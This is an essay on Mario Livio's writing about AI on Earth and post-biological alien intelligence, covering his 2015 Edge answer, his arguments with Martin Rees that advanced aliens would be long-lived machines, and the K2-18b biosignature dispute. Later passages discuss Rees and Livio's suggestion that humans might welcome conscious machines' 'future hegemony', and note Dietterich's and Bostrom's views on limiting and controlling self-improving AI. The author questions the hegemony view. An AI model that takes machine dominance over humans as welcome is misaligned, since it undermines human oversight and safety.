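# Mario Livio on intelligent machines on Earth and post-biological intelligence elsewhere

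## Who is Mario Livio, and where has he written about machine intelligence?

Mario Livio (born June 19, 1945, in Bucharest) is an Israeli-American astrophysicist who has written eight popular books on science and mathematics. From 1991 to 2015 he worked at the Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore, which operates the Hubble Space Telescope. He has published more than 400 scientific papers on topics including exploding stars, black holes, the expansion of the universe and planets around other stars. Since 2015 he has also written occasionally about the machine intelligence people are building on Earth and any intelligence that may exist elsewhere in the galaxy. He and the British astrophysicist Martin Rees have argued that advanced aliens, if they exist, would probably be machines.

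AI is a small part of this output. None of Livio's degrees or posts is in computer science, and he approaches the subject through his knowledge of how old stars are and how many of them have planets.

### Career and research

Livio's parents had to flee Romania for political reasons when he was a few months old, and his grandparents raised him. In 1950, when most Romanian Jews came under pressure to leave, he emigrated with his grandparents to Israel, as he recalls in USA Science Festival's *Black Holes, Supernovae and Dark Energy*. He studied physics and mathematics at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, received a master's degree in theoretical particle physics from the Weizmann Institute in 1972, and earned a doctorate in theoretical astrophysics from Tel Aviv University. He was a professor of physics at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology, from 1981 to 1991, according to Closer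 To Truth's *Mario Livio*.

Livio is a theorist, partly by circumstance. He told Weizmann Magazine (*Mario Livio*, 2016) that most Israeli astronomers worked with pencil and computer because Israel had only a small telescope in the Negev desert and they had no access to the large ones abroad. In 1980 he and two colleagues published one of the first multidimensional simulations of a star collapsing and exploding.

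Much of his later research concerns pairs of stars. In a close pair, the heavier star swells first as it ages and can engulf its companion. The two stellar cores then circle inside a single cloud of gas, which astronomers call a common envelope. Drag pulls the cores together, and the energy they lose heats and lifts the gas. If they lose enough, the envelope escapes and leaves the pair in a much tighter orbit. Livio helped pioneer this work and applied it to the shapes of planetary nebulae, the glowing shells of gas that dying stars shed. He also used it to study which pairs end as Type Ia supernovae, which are explosions of white dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars like the Sun. These explosions reach a predictable brightness, so astronomers can work out how far away they are and, from many of them, how fast the universe is expanding.

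His best-known prediction dates from 1989, when he, David Eichler, Tsvi Piran and David Schramm published a paper in *Nature* on colliding neutron stars. A neutron star has more mass than the Sun in a ball about 20 kilometers across. Two of them in orbit around each other lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, and spiral inward until they merge. Physicists already expected the waves. Livio and his colleagues argued that the collision would also throw out neutron-rich matter, in which atomic nuclei would quickly grow into heavy elements, and that it would release many neutrinos, which would in turn produce a burst of gamma rays. Satellites had been recording gamma-ray bursts for two decades, and nobody knew what caused them.

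The test came 28 years later, on August 17, 2017, when the LIGO and Virgo detectors picked up gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. About two seconds afterward, a satellite detected a short gamma-ray burst from the same part of the sky. Over the following days, astronomers observed a fading glow of the kind expected from newly formed heavy elements. Only the neutrinos went undetected, as expected at that distance.

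After about 2010 Livio turned to the planets of other stars and the emergence of life. In a series of papers, he and the astrophysicist Rebecca G. Martin asked how unusual the Solar System is. Their 2013 paper was about asteroid belts, which may matter for life because asteroids can bring water and organic compounds to a young planet. In their models, such belts lie near the "snow line", the distance from a star beyond which water freezes. A belt lasts if a giant planet forms just outside it and doesn't drift inward, which would scatter the belt. Fewer than 4 percent of the giant planets then known around other stars orbited outside the snow line, and Martin and Livio suggested that the Solar System might be special.

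By 2015, with many more planets to compare, Martin and Livio had moved some way toward the opposite view. They found that the masses and densities of the Sun's giant planets were typical, as was the Solar System's age. The Solar System did seem unusual in having no planet inside Mercury's orbit and no "super-Earth", a planet somewhat heavier than ours, close to the Sun. Jupiter's distance from the Sun also seemed unusual, but they attributed most of the difference to the search methods of the time, which found planets on tight orbits most easily. The same bias weakens the 4 percent figure of 2013. Whether Earth is typical matters for Livio's later writing, because reasoning from human history to the history of aliens assumes that it is.

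### The popular books

Livio's second career, as a writer for the public, grew out of his teaching. In the 1980s the Technion filmed some of his courses for students who were away on military reserve duty, and their response made him think about reaching a wider audience. His first book, *The Accelerating Universe* (2000), was about astrophysics and did not sell especially well. He told Weizmann Magazine that he then decided to stop writing books about his own research area and use the time to explore others. *The Golden Ratio* (2002), a history of the number phi, became a bestseller and won two prizes for popular mathematics. *The Equation That Couldn't Be Solved* (2005) and *Is God a Mathematician?* (2009) are also about mathematics. He then wrote about the mistakes of great scientists in *Brilliant Blunders* (2013), curiosity in *Why?* (2017), and Galileo in *Galileo and the Science Deniers*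 (2020).

Livio's shorter pieces also cover a wide range of subjects. He has written in Scientific American about dark energy, Einstein's religious views and an essay on alien life that Winston Churchill wrote in 1939. His eighth book, *Is Earth Exceptional?* (2024), written with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, departs from his usual practice of writing books outside his own field, because by then he had worked on the emergence of life for more than ten years.

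### The vocabulary of the search

Astronomers who look for life usually begin with a star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which a rocky planet can have liquid water on its surface. Closer in, the water boils away, and farther out it freezes. A planet in the zone may still have no water or life, so observers also look for a biosignature, a sign of life that can be detected from a distance. The standard example is abundant oxygen together with methane in a planet's atmosphere. These gases react with each other and disappear, so if a planet has plenty of both, something must keep replacing them, and on Earth living things do most of this.

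A technosignature is a remotely detectable sign of technology, such as an artificial signal or waste heat. The heat might come from a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure or swarm of structures that captures much of a star's light for energy. On Earth, signs of technology appeared long after signs of life. In *If Aliens Exist, Here’s How We’ll Find Them* (Nautilus, 2021), Rees and Livio imagine aliens who have watched this planet from the start. For the first two billion years, the aliens would probably not have recognized it as a home of life, and radio emissions with no natural explanation would have reached them only from the last century or so.

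In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), scientists look for technosignatures, mostly radio or laser signals. One of their instruments is the Allen Telescope Array, a field of radio dishes about 300 miles north of San Francisco. SETI has not found anyone, even though the galaxy seems old enough to have been settled many times over. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox.

Livio has told the story behind the name at least twice, first with the astrophysicist Joseph Silk and later with Rees. According to Livio and Silk (2017), in *Where are they?*, the physicist Enrico Fermi was visiting Los Alamos, most likely in the summer of 1950. On the way to lunch, he and three colleagues joked about a *New Yorker* cartoon in which aliens steal New York's public trash cans. In the middle of the meal, Fermi returned to the subject and asked where everybody was. Rees and Livio acknowledge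 in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that historians and scientists disagree about exactly what he meant.

In Nautilus, Rees and Livio estimate that travelers using only propellants we already know could settle the whole galaxy in less time than has passed since the Cambrian explosion, a little over 500 million years ago. They also put the galaxy's age at about twice that of the Solar System, which makes it some nine billion years old. Successive waves of settlement could therefore have crossed the galaxy well over a dozen times. This poses a paradox only if we assume that technological civilizations arise fairly often and that at least one of them wants to spread.

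Some explanations for why we have found no alien civilizations suppose a Great Filter, a step between lifeless matter and a galaxy-wide civilization that almost nothing gets past. The economist Robin Hanson named the idea in the 1990s. If the step is behind us, for instance at the origin of life or the move from single-celled to multicellular life, then complex life is rare and humans may be alone in the Milky Way. If it is still ahead, most civilizations that get as far as ours come to an end, and ours may too. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio proposed their machine aliens as a different way to think about why we have found no one.

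Post-biological intelligence is intelligence that runs on machines and descends from beings that evolved biologically. Rees and Livio more often write "electronic" or "inorganic" intelligence. The SETI Institute, a research organization in California, has in mind machines with general intelligence that engineers build and that then design better machines. Nautilus also describes a gradual route, in which settlers poorly suited to Mars modify themselves with genetic and cyborg technology, and their descendants may one day abandon biological bodies altogether. A machine needs neither liquid water nor an atmosphere, so it need not stay in a habitable zone and might leave a technosignature where no biosignature could appear.

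### The texts and their dates

Of the five texts that matter most here, Livio wrote only the first alone, which limits what can be attributed to him personally. Attribution is hardest in his work with Rees, who was Britain's Astronomer Royal when they wrote together. Rees (2023), in *If alien life is artificially intelligent, it may be stranger*, made much the same case for the BBC without Livio. He reused a phrase from their 2021 article, which describes organic intelligence as a "brief interlude" before the machines take over. Some of the argument is plainly Rees's own, so it is fairest to credit their joint work to both men.

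Sources give different dates for their second article. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a critical essay, dates it to 2024. But AIPressRoom's *UK Royal Astronomer Says Alien Life Might Be Mega-Weird AI*, a news item about Rees's BBC piece of October 2023, places the joint article "back in June", which means June 2023. The later date may come from the author note now under the article, which lists a book from September 2024.

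- February 2015: Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, answers the question "What do you think about machines that think?", which John Brockman put that year to about 200 thinkers for his website Edge. The full essay, with a short introduction, is also available as HuffPost's *Intelligent Machines*.
- March 2017: Livio and Silk take up Fermi's question in *Physics Today* and suggest that within three decades we may know whether life beyond the Solar System is rare.
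- February 24, 2021: Rees and Livio, in Nautilus, move from the future of human spaceflight to the machines that may follow us, and to what SETI should look for.
- June 2023: Rees and Livio, in Scientific American, apply the same ideas to the Fermi paradox.
- September 2024: *Is Earth Exceptional? The Quest for Cosmic Life*, with Jack Szostak, covers the origin of life on Earth and the astronomical search for it elsewhere.

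## What has Livio said about AI on Earth, from the 2015 essay onward?

Livio's 2015 answer to Edge is more about astronomy than computers. He compares building AI with searching for intelligent aliens, and asks which will succeed first and which success would matter more.

### The essay, step by step

The HuffPost version opens with two warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In 2010 Hawking said that, judging by human history, a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy us. In 2014 he said that full AI could end the human race. Livio remarks that the two statements, if taken seriously, could imply that we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior AI. He doesn't pursue this point or rebut either warning, and he doesn't mention Hawking in the Edge answer that follows.

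In his prompt for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman quoted Hawking on AI and mentioned "existential risks", all but inviting contributors to discuss the danger. Many of the 186 respondents did, but Livio began his essay with planets.

Livio first broadens the word "machine", which lets him bring aliens into an answer about AI. He writes that nature has already made thinking machines on Earth, namely humans, and could have made others in the habitable zones of other stars. When he later imagines alien "machines" more advanced than we are, he puts the word in quotation marks and uses it for anything that thinks, biological or not. He did not argue that advanced aliens would be post-biological until six years later, with Rees.

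Livio adds that a few tenths of the Milky Way's stars have a roughly Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even two tenths would mean at least 20 billion such planets. If life on planets around other stars is "not extremely uncommon", he writes, we could find some form of it within about 30 years. If life is ubiquitous, we might get lucky and find it within 10, with the help of two space telescopes then in preparation. TESS finds planets by detecting the slight dimming of a star when a planet crosses in front of it, and the James Webb Space Telescope can analyze the atmospheres of some of those planets. Both forecasts depend on how often life starts on suitable planets, which we can't learn by counting them.

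Livio admits that primitive organisms are not thinking machines, and on Earth some 3.5 billion years passed between the first life and *Homo sapiens*. But about half of the galaxy's Sun-like stars are older than the Sun. He concludes that if evolution on Earth is not entirely atypical, the galaxy may already be "teeming" with places that have beings more advanced than us, perhaps by a few billion years. He and Rees later used the same head start to argue for machine aliens.

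Livio next asks whether we can, and should, try to find these beings. In an answer that also covers AI, he says he believes we have almost no freedom to decide, because human curiosity has repeatedly proved to be "an unstoppable drive". This predicts what we will do but doesn't settle whether we should do it. The prediction, even if correct, doesn't weaken Hawking's warnings. If people can't refrain from something dangerous, they have all the more reason to ask how to make it safer.

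Curiosity drives both projects, so Livio looks to money to judge which will succeed first. AI promises enormous profits, "at least at some point", whereas the search for life usually needs the budget of a large national space agency and offers no profit soon. He thinks this may give AI the advantage, though he adds that astronomers have a strong sense that they are close to finding life, or at least to setting a limit on how common it can be. The comparison is a little uneven, because he measures AI by whether it equals humans, while the astronomers' optimism is about "life of some form", which might be bacteria. The Webb telescope can look for an atmosphere that living things have altered, but it wasn't designed to find a civilization.

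Livio ends by asking whether building thinking machines or discovering alien life would be the bigger revolution. He concedes that thinking machines will affect our lives at once, while the discovery of alien life may not, but he still thinks the discovery would be the bigger revolution. Copernicus moved Earth from the center of the universe, and Darwin placed humans among the animals. In Livio's view, the existence of an intelligent civilization on Earth is our "last bastion for being special". He therefore argues that finding intelligent aliens, or showing that they are exceedingly rare, would rival the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions combined.

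Discovering intelligent aliens would continue what Copernicus and Darwin began, but proof that we are nearly alone would undo part of it. AI could also threaten the bastion. If humans are special because they are intelligent, a machine that equals them removes the distinction without any astronomical discovery. Livio could reply that humans would have built the machine, so Earth would still be the only known home of a civilization. His wording fits that reply, but he doesn't discuss the point.

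### The forecasts in December 2026

Livio expected TESS to launch in 2017 and Webb in 2018, but TESS launched in April 2018 and Webb on December 25, 2021. Webb began regular observations in the middle of 2022. When Livio's ten-year forecast ended in early 2025, astronomers had less than three years of Webb data, about half of what he could have expected. Nobody has confirmed life on another planet. This hardly counts against him, because he said only that we could get lucky if life were ubiquitous, which is very hard to prove wrong. His 30-year forecast runs until about 2045.

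The nearest thing to a discovery came in April 2025 and concerned K2-18b, a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as heavy. When a planet passes in front of its star, each gas in its atmosphere absorbs particular wavelengths of starlight, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. In a mid-infrared spectrum from Webb, the astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan and his colleagues saw signs of dimethyl sulfide, dimethyl disulfide or both. On Earth, living things produce these sulfur compounds, and marine plankton are the main source of dimethyl sulfide. The statistical confidence was about three sigma, which means roughly that random noise alone would produce so strong a signal about three times in a thousand. Physicists usually want that chance to be far lower before they announce a discovery.

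Other astronomers soon disputed the signal. Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, reprocessed the same data and attributed the signal to the instrument. Webb's detector records the spectrum in rows of pixels, and astronomers average neighboring rows to reduce the noise. Before averaging, the measured transit depth differed by an average of 663 parts per million from one row to the next, while the features in the published spectrum were typically only about 250 parts per million. The averaged spectrum also changed with the number of rows in each group and where the grouping started. When the team grouped the rows by eight, 87.5 percent of its analyses did not favor the sulfur compounds. The team concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence of biosignatures on K2-18b.

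New observations at shorter wavelengths didn't confirm the claim. Hu and colleagues, in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025), used Webb to watch the planet cross its star four more times. They firmly detected methane and carbon dioxide but found only marginal signals of dimethyl sulfide. Even a firm detection would leave open whether life produced the compound, because astronomers have also found it in a comet and in the gas between the stars, where it must form without life.

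Madhusudhan's group has since responded to the criticism that the signal was noise. Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, reasoned that a strong instrument fault should leave a similar pattern in the spectra of very different planets, and that random noise should leave no pattern common to several of them. They searched ten planets for more than 150 gases. They found hints of complex molecules in K2-18b and two other temperate planets of similar size, but not in the seven planets that are too hot or too large for life, which makes an instrument fault less likely. Webb had observed each planet only once in this way, and the group wants more observations before it names the molecules or says whether life made them. As of September 2026, even the astronomers who first reported the signal do not claim to have found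 life. K2-18b is also an odd test of Livio's forecast, which he based on roughly Earth-sized planets, because it has a thick hydrogen-rich atmosphere and nobody knows whether there is an ocean underneath.

AI has moved much faster. Livio calls the point at which AI matches or surpasses humans the singularity, and he gave no date for it. The evidence that AI has reached that point is mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). But when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

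The argument from profit has held up well, including the cautious "at some point". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's history also supports the argument. It started as a nonprofit in December 2015, ten months after Livio's essay, and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more capital than it could raise from donors.

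### Is curiosity unstoppable?

Livio had been studying curiosity for some years when he wrote the essay, and he kept using his phrase afterward. When his book *Why?* came out in 2017, the Baltimore radio station WYPR introduced him as someone who considers curiosity an unstoppable drive. But on his book tour he also described how people had suppressed it. In a talk recorded in The Seattle Public Library's *Mario Livio discusses "Why?"*, he said that rulers, and sometimes the Church, had tried to build a wall around certain kinds of knowledge. His examples included medieval orthodoxy about the solar system, the Nazi exhibition of "degenerate art" in 1937, and the destruction of ancient monuments by the Taliban and ISIS. He also discussed Malala Yousafzai, whom the Taliban shot because she campaigned for girls' education. When an audience member asked what suppresses curiosity, he added budget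 cuts at the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research in the United States, and the loss of public money for the arts.

The two positions are compatible if we distinguish curiosity from the means to pursue it. Livio told the same audience that curiosity is largely genetic, which puts it beyond any government's power to abolish. But a government can close a laboratory, and both projects in his essay depend on expensive equipment. His argument requires that the work continue, which is a much stronger claim than that people will stay curious.

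His own field provides a good test. In October 1992 NASA began a search for radio signals from other civilizations. A year later the US Congress ended it, after Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada attacked it as a waste of taxpayers' money. Astronomers lost their main search program even though they were as curious as before.

The best reply on Livio's behalf is that Congress delayed the search by less than two years. The SETI Institute raised private donations, took over part of the equipment and was observing again in 1995 under the name Project Phoenix. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million for a further ten-year search, Breakthrough Listen. However, NASA had planned both a close look at selected nearby stars and a survey of the whole sky, and Project Phoenix continued only the first. The reply also weakens Livio's claim elsewhere in the essay that the search for life usually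 needs the money of national space agencies, which is true of a telescope like Webb but much less true of listening for radio signals.

AI differs from SETI in a way that favors Livio's prediction, because private investors already pay for most AI work. A legislature that merely withdrew its grants would change little. To slow the work, the legislature would have to ban or limit it by law, or the companies would have to hold back together, an option people were seriously discussing in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rival companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the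 Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

Executives who speak in favor of a slower pace evidently think that people can choose one. Competition and the law stand in their way, and neither has much to do with curiosity. So far, at least, events have gone as Livio predicted. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025. This supports Livio's "almost certainly will" about progress toward the singularity, but it doesn't show that anyone lacks the freedom to do otherwise.

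In the Seattle talk, Livio also offered his own motto, that curiosity is the best remedy for fear. He explained that we often fear what we don't understand, so we should learn more about it. He was not speaking of AI, but the motto suggests how he might have answered Hawking. Curiosity can relieve fears that rest on ignorance, but people who study a real danger closely may end up more afraid.

### Benevolent machines and conscious ones

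Livio returned to the future of AI in his articles with Rees. In Nautilus they wrote that few people doubt that machines will gradually surpass or enhance more and more human abilities, and that the only disagreement is about when. They cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects it within decades, and more cautious scientists who think it will take centuries. In 2021 they thought that inorganic intelligence might overtake humans in "a few more centuries", and in Scientific American two years later they shortened this to one or two. They gave no calculation for either figure. "Few doubt" also overstated the agreement among experts, at least in 2015. Among the respondents to Brockman's question, the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa doubted that machines would be capable of abstract thought, and the computer scientist David Gelernter denied that a computer could be happy.

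One clause in the Nautilus article comes close to Hawking's warning about AI. Rees and Livio expect the fastest changes to happen away from Earth, among settlers who redesign themselves. They would not wish for such rapid changes here, and they add that our survival may depend on ensuring that AI on Earth remains "benevolent". They don't say what benevolence would mean, who would ensure it or how. The word "remains" also implies that AI is already benevolent. The 2023 article has no similar clause.

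Some of the computer scientists who answered Brockman in 2015 were much more specific. *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a collection of excerpts published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, includes a short essay by Thomas Dietterich on how to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Dietterich says this would take four steps: a system must be able to run experiments on the world, discover simplifying structures that make hard reasoning manageable, design new computing methods, and give its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He argues that only the fourth step is dangerous, so engineers should limit the resources that an automated design system can pass on, much as they already do when they test new devices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gizmodo quoted at the time,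 called for more research on how to control a superintelligence, including how to transfer human values to software.

Livio seems to have made no policy or technical proposal of this kind. None of the articles listed under *Select Popular Science Writing* on his website is about AI safety, though the list covers only some of his work. His views on AI therefore amount to a forecast and a few value judgments.

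The boldest of those judgments is that how we feel about the far future should depend on whether electronic intelligences are conscious. Rees and Livio ask whether these machines would have an inner life or would be what philosophers call zombies, beings that behave like conscious ones but experience nothing. They think a future that belongs to zombies seems "rather bleak", but that we should welcome the machines' "future hegemony" if they are conscious. They therefore disagree with people who dismiss the question as a quibble over words, like asking whether submarines swim.

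The first half is easier to accept than the second. A galaxy full of activity that nobody experiences does seem a poor successor to one with people in it, at least to anyone who thinks value depends on experience. But consciousness doesn't guarantee good experiences. Conscious machines could suffer, or be cruel to one another or to us, and hegemony would give them power over others. Rees and Livio admit in Nautilus that they have "absolutely no idea" what would motivate fully autonomous machines, and in both articles they conclude that we will be unable to fathom the intentions of any such intelligence. It is hard to see how we could know enough about these machines to welcome their rule.

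Perhaps they mean only that a future with conscious machines would be better than one with unconscious machines. This more modest claim doesn't require them to predict what the machines would do to us, but it holds only if the machines' lives are, on the whole, worth living. Their remark about benevolence suggests they see that consciousness isn't enough, since they make human survival depend on an AI's benevolence. Hawking's first warning supports this point, because he feared advanced aliens on the basis of what humans, who are conscious, had done in the past.

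## Why does Livio think that advanced aliens would be machines?

Livio's argument is mainly about time. If a species builds machines smarter than itself within a few centuries of learning to send radio signals, and the machines then last for billions of years, anyone who came across that civilization at a random moment would almost certainly find the machines. Livio adopted this view fairly late, after other people had published most of the reasoning.

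### From a closing note to a thesis

When Livio wrote about alien "machines" in 2015, he meant living beings that think. He and Silk discussed artificial ones two years later, at the end of the *Physics Today* article, in a passage they called speculative. They suggested that biological intelligence may be only a very brief phase in the evolution of complexity, and that the "singularity", by which Livio now meant the dominance of inorganic intelligence, could follow it. Advanced species would then probably float in space, since gravity helps life to begin but is otherwise a liability. They would still have to stay near a star for energy.

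With Rees, the afterthought became the main idea, first in Nautilus in 2021 and then in Scientific American in 2023.

### The argument in order

Rees and Livio first argue that chemistry and metabolism limit how large an organic brain can grow and how much it can process, and they suspect that ours is already near the limit. They don't elaborate, but the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so a bigger one would need more food. Messages would also take longer to cross it, because nerve signals travel at roughly 100 meters per second at best. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued for machine aliens in Nautilus in December 2016, also noted that neurons peak at about 200 cycles per second, while the transistors in a processor reach billions.

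Rees and Livio argue that electronic computers have no such limits, so artificial thought will eventually swamp the organic kind, however we define thinking. The change will also be quick. Natural selection took billions of years to produce humans, but technology advances over decades or centuries, less than a millionth of the time that lies ahead. In 2021 they wrote that the products of this technology could surpass us by as much as we have surpassed slime mold, and in 2023 they made the same comparison with a comb jelly.

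They then argue that even if life elsewhere followed a path like Earth's, its main stages would be unlikely to happen at the same time as ours. A planet that lags far behind would show no sign of technology, while one around an older star could be a billion years or more ahead. Human technological civilization is a few thousand years old at most and may have only a century or two left before machines overtake it. We are therefore very unlikely to catch another civilization in the same short phase. Its machines, however, could keep evolving for billions of years. They could also live away from planets, and might even prefer zero gravity for building very large structures.

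Rees and Livio conclude that whatever SETI may find will not be organic, will not have stayed on the surface of its home planet, and will have motives we will not be able to fathom. They grew more confident about the first conclusion between their two articles. In 2021 they wrote that intelligent life was "likely not to be organic", and in 2023 that it "will not be". Yet they became less sure that the machines would last. In 2021 they wrote that inorganic intelligence "will then persist" for billions of years, and in 2023 that it "might". The first conclusion depends on the machines lasting, so the 2021 wording, "likely", is better.

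Even "inorganic" may be too narrow. The physicist Paul Davies, who also expects to find designed alien minds, thinks engineers will grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells. For that reason, Davies (2015) proposed dropping the word "artificial" in *"Designed Intelligence" (DI)*. Schneider likewise counts a biological mind with enough enhancements as postbiological. The argument supports the broader claim that the aliens would be designed, whatever their material.

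The conclusion that the machines would leave their planet has a different weakness. Rees and Livio explain why machines could leave, but to predict that they will, we would have to know what they want, and Rees and Livio say we can't. Rees and Livio are also unsure where the machines would go. Livio and Silk placed them close to a star, whereas in Nautilus they might move far from all stars, because thinking is easier in the cold. A better reason to expect a move is that planets change. Livio and Silk note that as the Sun brightens, Earth will lose all its water within about two billion years, and much later the Sun will swell and scorch or swallow it. Machines that lasted that long would have to leave, but machines a few million years old could still be on their home planet.

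### What the timing requires

Rees and Livio don't calculate how much commoner machines should be, but the sum is short. If civilizations arise at a steady rate, the number of each kind at a random moment depends on how many reach that phase and how long it lasts:

machine civilizations ÷ biological civilizations = f × (length of the machine phase ÷ length of the biological phase)

Here f is the fraction of technological civilizations that make the transition. If, for illustration, the biological phase lasts 10,000 years and the machine phase a billion, the machine phase is 100,000 times as long, so biological and machine civilizations are equally common when f is only 1 in 100,000. The table keeps the biological phase at 10,000 years and shortens the machine phase.

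| Length of the machine phase | f at which the two kinds are equally common | Machine civilizations per biological one if f is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 years | 1 (every civilization) | 0.5 |
| 1,000 years | none: machines are always rarer | 0.05 |

The argument can therefore hold even if f is very small, but it fails if the machines last no longer than their makers did. In that case, biological civilizations are at least as common as machine ones, even if every species builds machines.

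If one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every 10 million years and half of them make the transition, then at a random moment we should expect an average of 0.001 biological civilizations and about 50 machine ones. The galaxy would usually have no biological civilizations at all. Rees and Livio make a similar point in Nautilus about the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake presented in 1961 for estimating the number of civilizations in the galaxy. They argue that we must reinterpret its last factor, how long a civilization lasts, because an organic civilization may last only millennia while its "electronic diaspora" could continue for billions of years.

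In their calculation, Rees and Livio also assume, without giving a reason, that species that never build such machines die out as quickly as the others are replaced. If half of all civilizations refrained from building superior machines and survived for a billion years, biological and machine civilizations would be about equally common. Nobody has any evidence that machine civilizations would last a billion years, either. Computers wear out within decades, so a machine civilization would have to keep repairing and copying itself for far longer than any technology we know has existed.

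The historian of astronomy Steven Dick had already made a similar calculation. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), he compared a biological phase of about a thousand years with a billion years and concluded that only one civilization in a million is biological. This assumes that f is 1, which Dick justified with what he called the Intelligence Principle, according to which any society that can increase its intelligence will do so, or will fail to do so at its peril. The peril comes from competitors, so the principle is less convincing for a planet whose inhabitants have agreed on a common policy. Dick also acknowledged that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth.

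### Do computers escape the limits?

The phrase "no such limits" is too strong if it means that computers can grow without end. Later in the same Nautilus article, Rees and Livio say that fundamental physics limits any future intelligence by the number of protons within reach and the total energy available.

Their remark about thinking in the cold relates to another physical limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat when it erases one bit of information, and that this minimum is proportional to the absolute temperature. It is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and a hundredth of that at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of the radiation that fills space today. Present-day chips use vastly more than the minimum, so engineers can still make them much more efficient, but not indefinitely.

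Size is a problem for computers as well as for brains, because no signal travels faster than light. Light takes about a billionth of a second to cross a computer the size of a human head and about a twenty-fifth of a second to cross one the size of Earth. Schneider imagines an AI that uses all the matter in the galaxy for computing. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross such an AI, so the AI could hardly think as a single mind on any timescale we would recognize.

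None of this does much to strengthen the case for the organic brain. Rees and Livio need only the narrower claim that a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull, run on food or send signals along nerves, which is plainly true. But more processing power doesn't automatically mean more intelligence. According to Smithsonian Magazine, some scientists argue that machines can become only as smart as their designers. That is hard to maintain now that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Nobody has been able to test whether machines could keep improving for millions of years after their makers had gone.

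### The head start and Brandon Carter's objection

Alien machines with a head start of a billion years would have to come from planets around older stars. Livio and Silk cited the estimate that about half of the stars in the galaxy's disk are older than the Sun, and a calculation that about 80 percent of today's Earth-like planets may have formed before Earth. But those planets would also need inhabitants who build machines, and in 1983 the astrophysicist Brandon Carter argued that such inhabitants are exceedingly rare.

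Carter compared the time that evolution needs to produce intelligent beings with the lifetime of a star. Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years, so the two times differ by only about a factor of two. Yet they seem unrelated, since evolution depends on biochemistry and natural selection, and a star's lifetime depends on nuclear reactions. Two unrelated times that could each have almost any value would normally be very different.

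If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than stars last, it would be odd that it took so long on Earth. If it usually takes much longer, perhaps a trillion years, nearly all stars die before it appears. On the few planets where it happens to evolve in time, it will probably have taken a good part of the star's life, as it has here. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than stars last. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007), he accepted that primitive life may be relatively common but still held that civilizations like ours need an exceptional run of luck. If he is right, there are hardly any civilizations to build intelligent machines, so such machines are very rare however long each one lasts.

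Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, attacked the assumption that the two times are unrelated. He used the arrival of life on land as a stand-in for the arrival of intelligence and described how a star might control it:

1. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths between about 200 and 300 nanometers kills cells. Among the gases likely to be in an atmosphere, only ozone absorbs it well, so life can't spread over dry land until an ozone layer has formed.
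2. Ozone forms from oxygen. In Livio's model, the first oxygen appears when ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths splits water vapor. On Earth he took this stage to have lasted about 2.4 billion years, with another 1.6 billion before the ozone was thick enough.
3. The stronger the ultraviolet light, the shorter the first stage. Heavier stars give off more of this light and also burn out sooner. Evolution should therefore be quick around short-lived stars and slow around long-lived ones.

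From standard relations between the mass, brightness and lifetime of stars, Livio obtained an approximate formula:

evolution time ÷ star's lifetime ≈ 0.4 × (star's lifetime ÷ Sun's lifetime)^1.7

For the Sun, this gives a ratio of 0.4, or 4 billion years out of 10 billion. For a star that lives half as long, it gives about 0.12, or 600 million years out of 5 billion. At about 1.7 times the Sun's lifetime, the ratio reaches 1, and land life would appear just as the star was dying. Livio took longer-lived stars to be more numerous, so most planets with complex life should orbit stars with lifetimes near that upper limit, where the two times are close. We should therefore expect a near match like Earth's, and we can't infer from it whether civilizations are rare.

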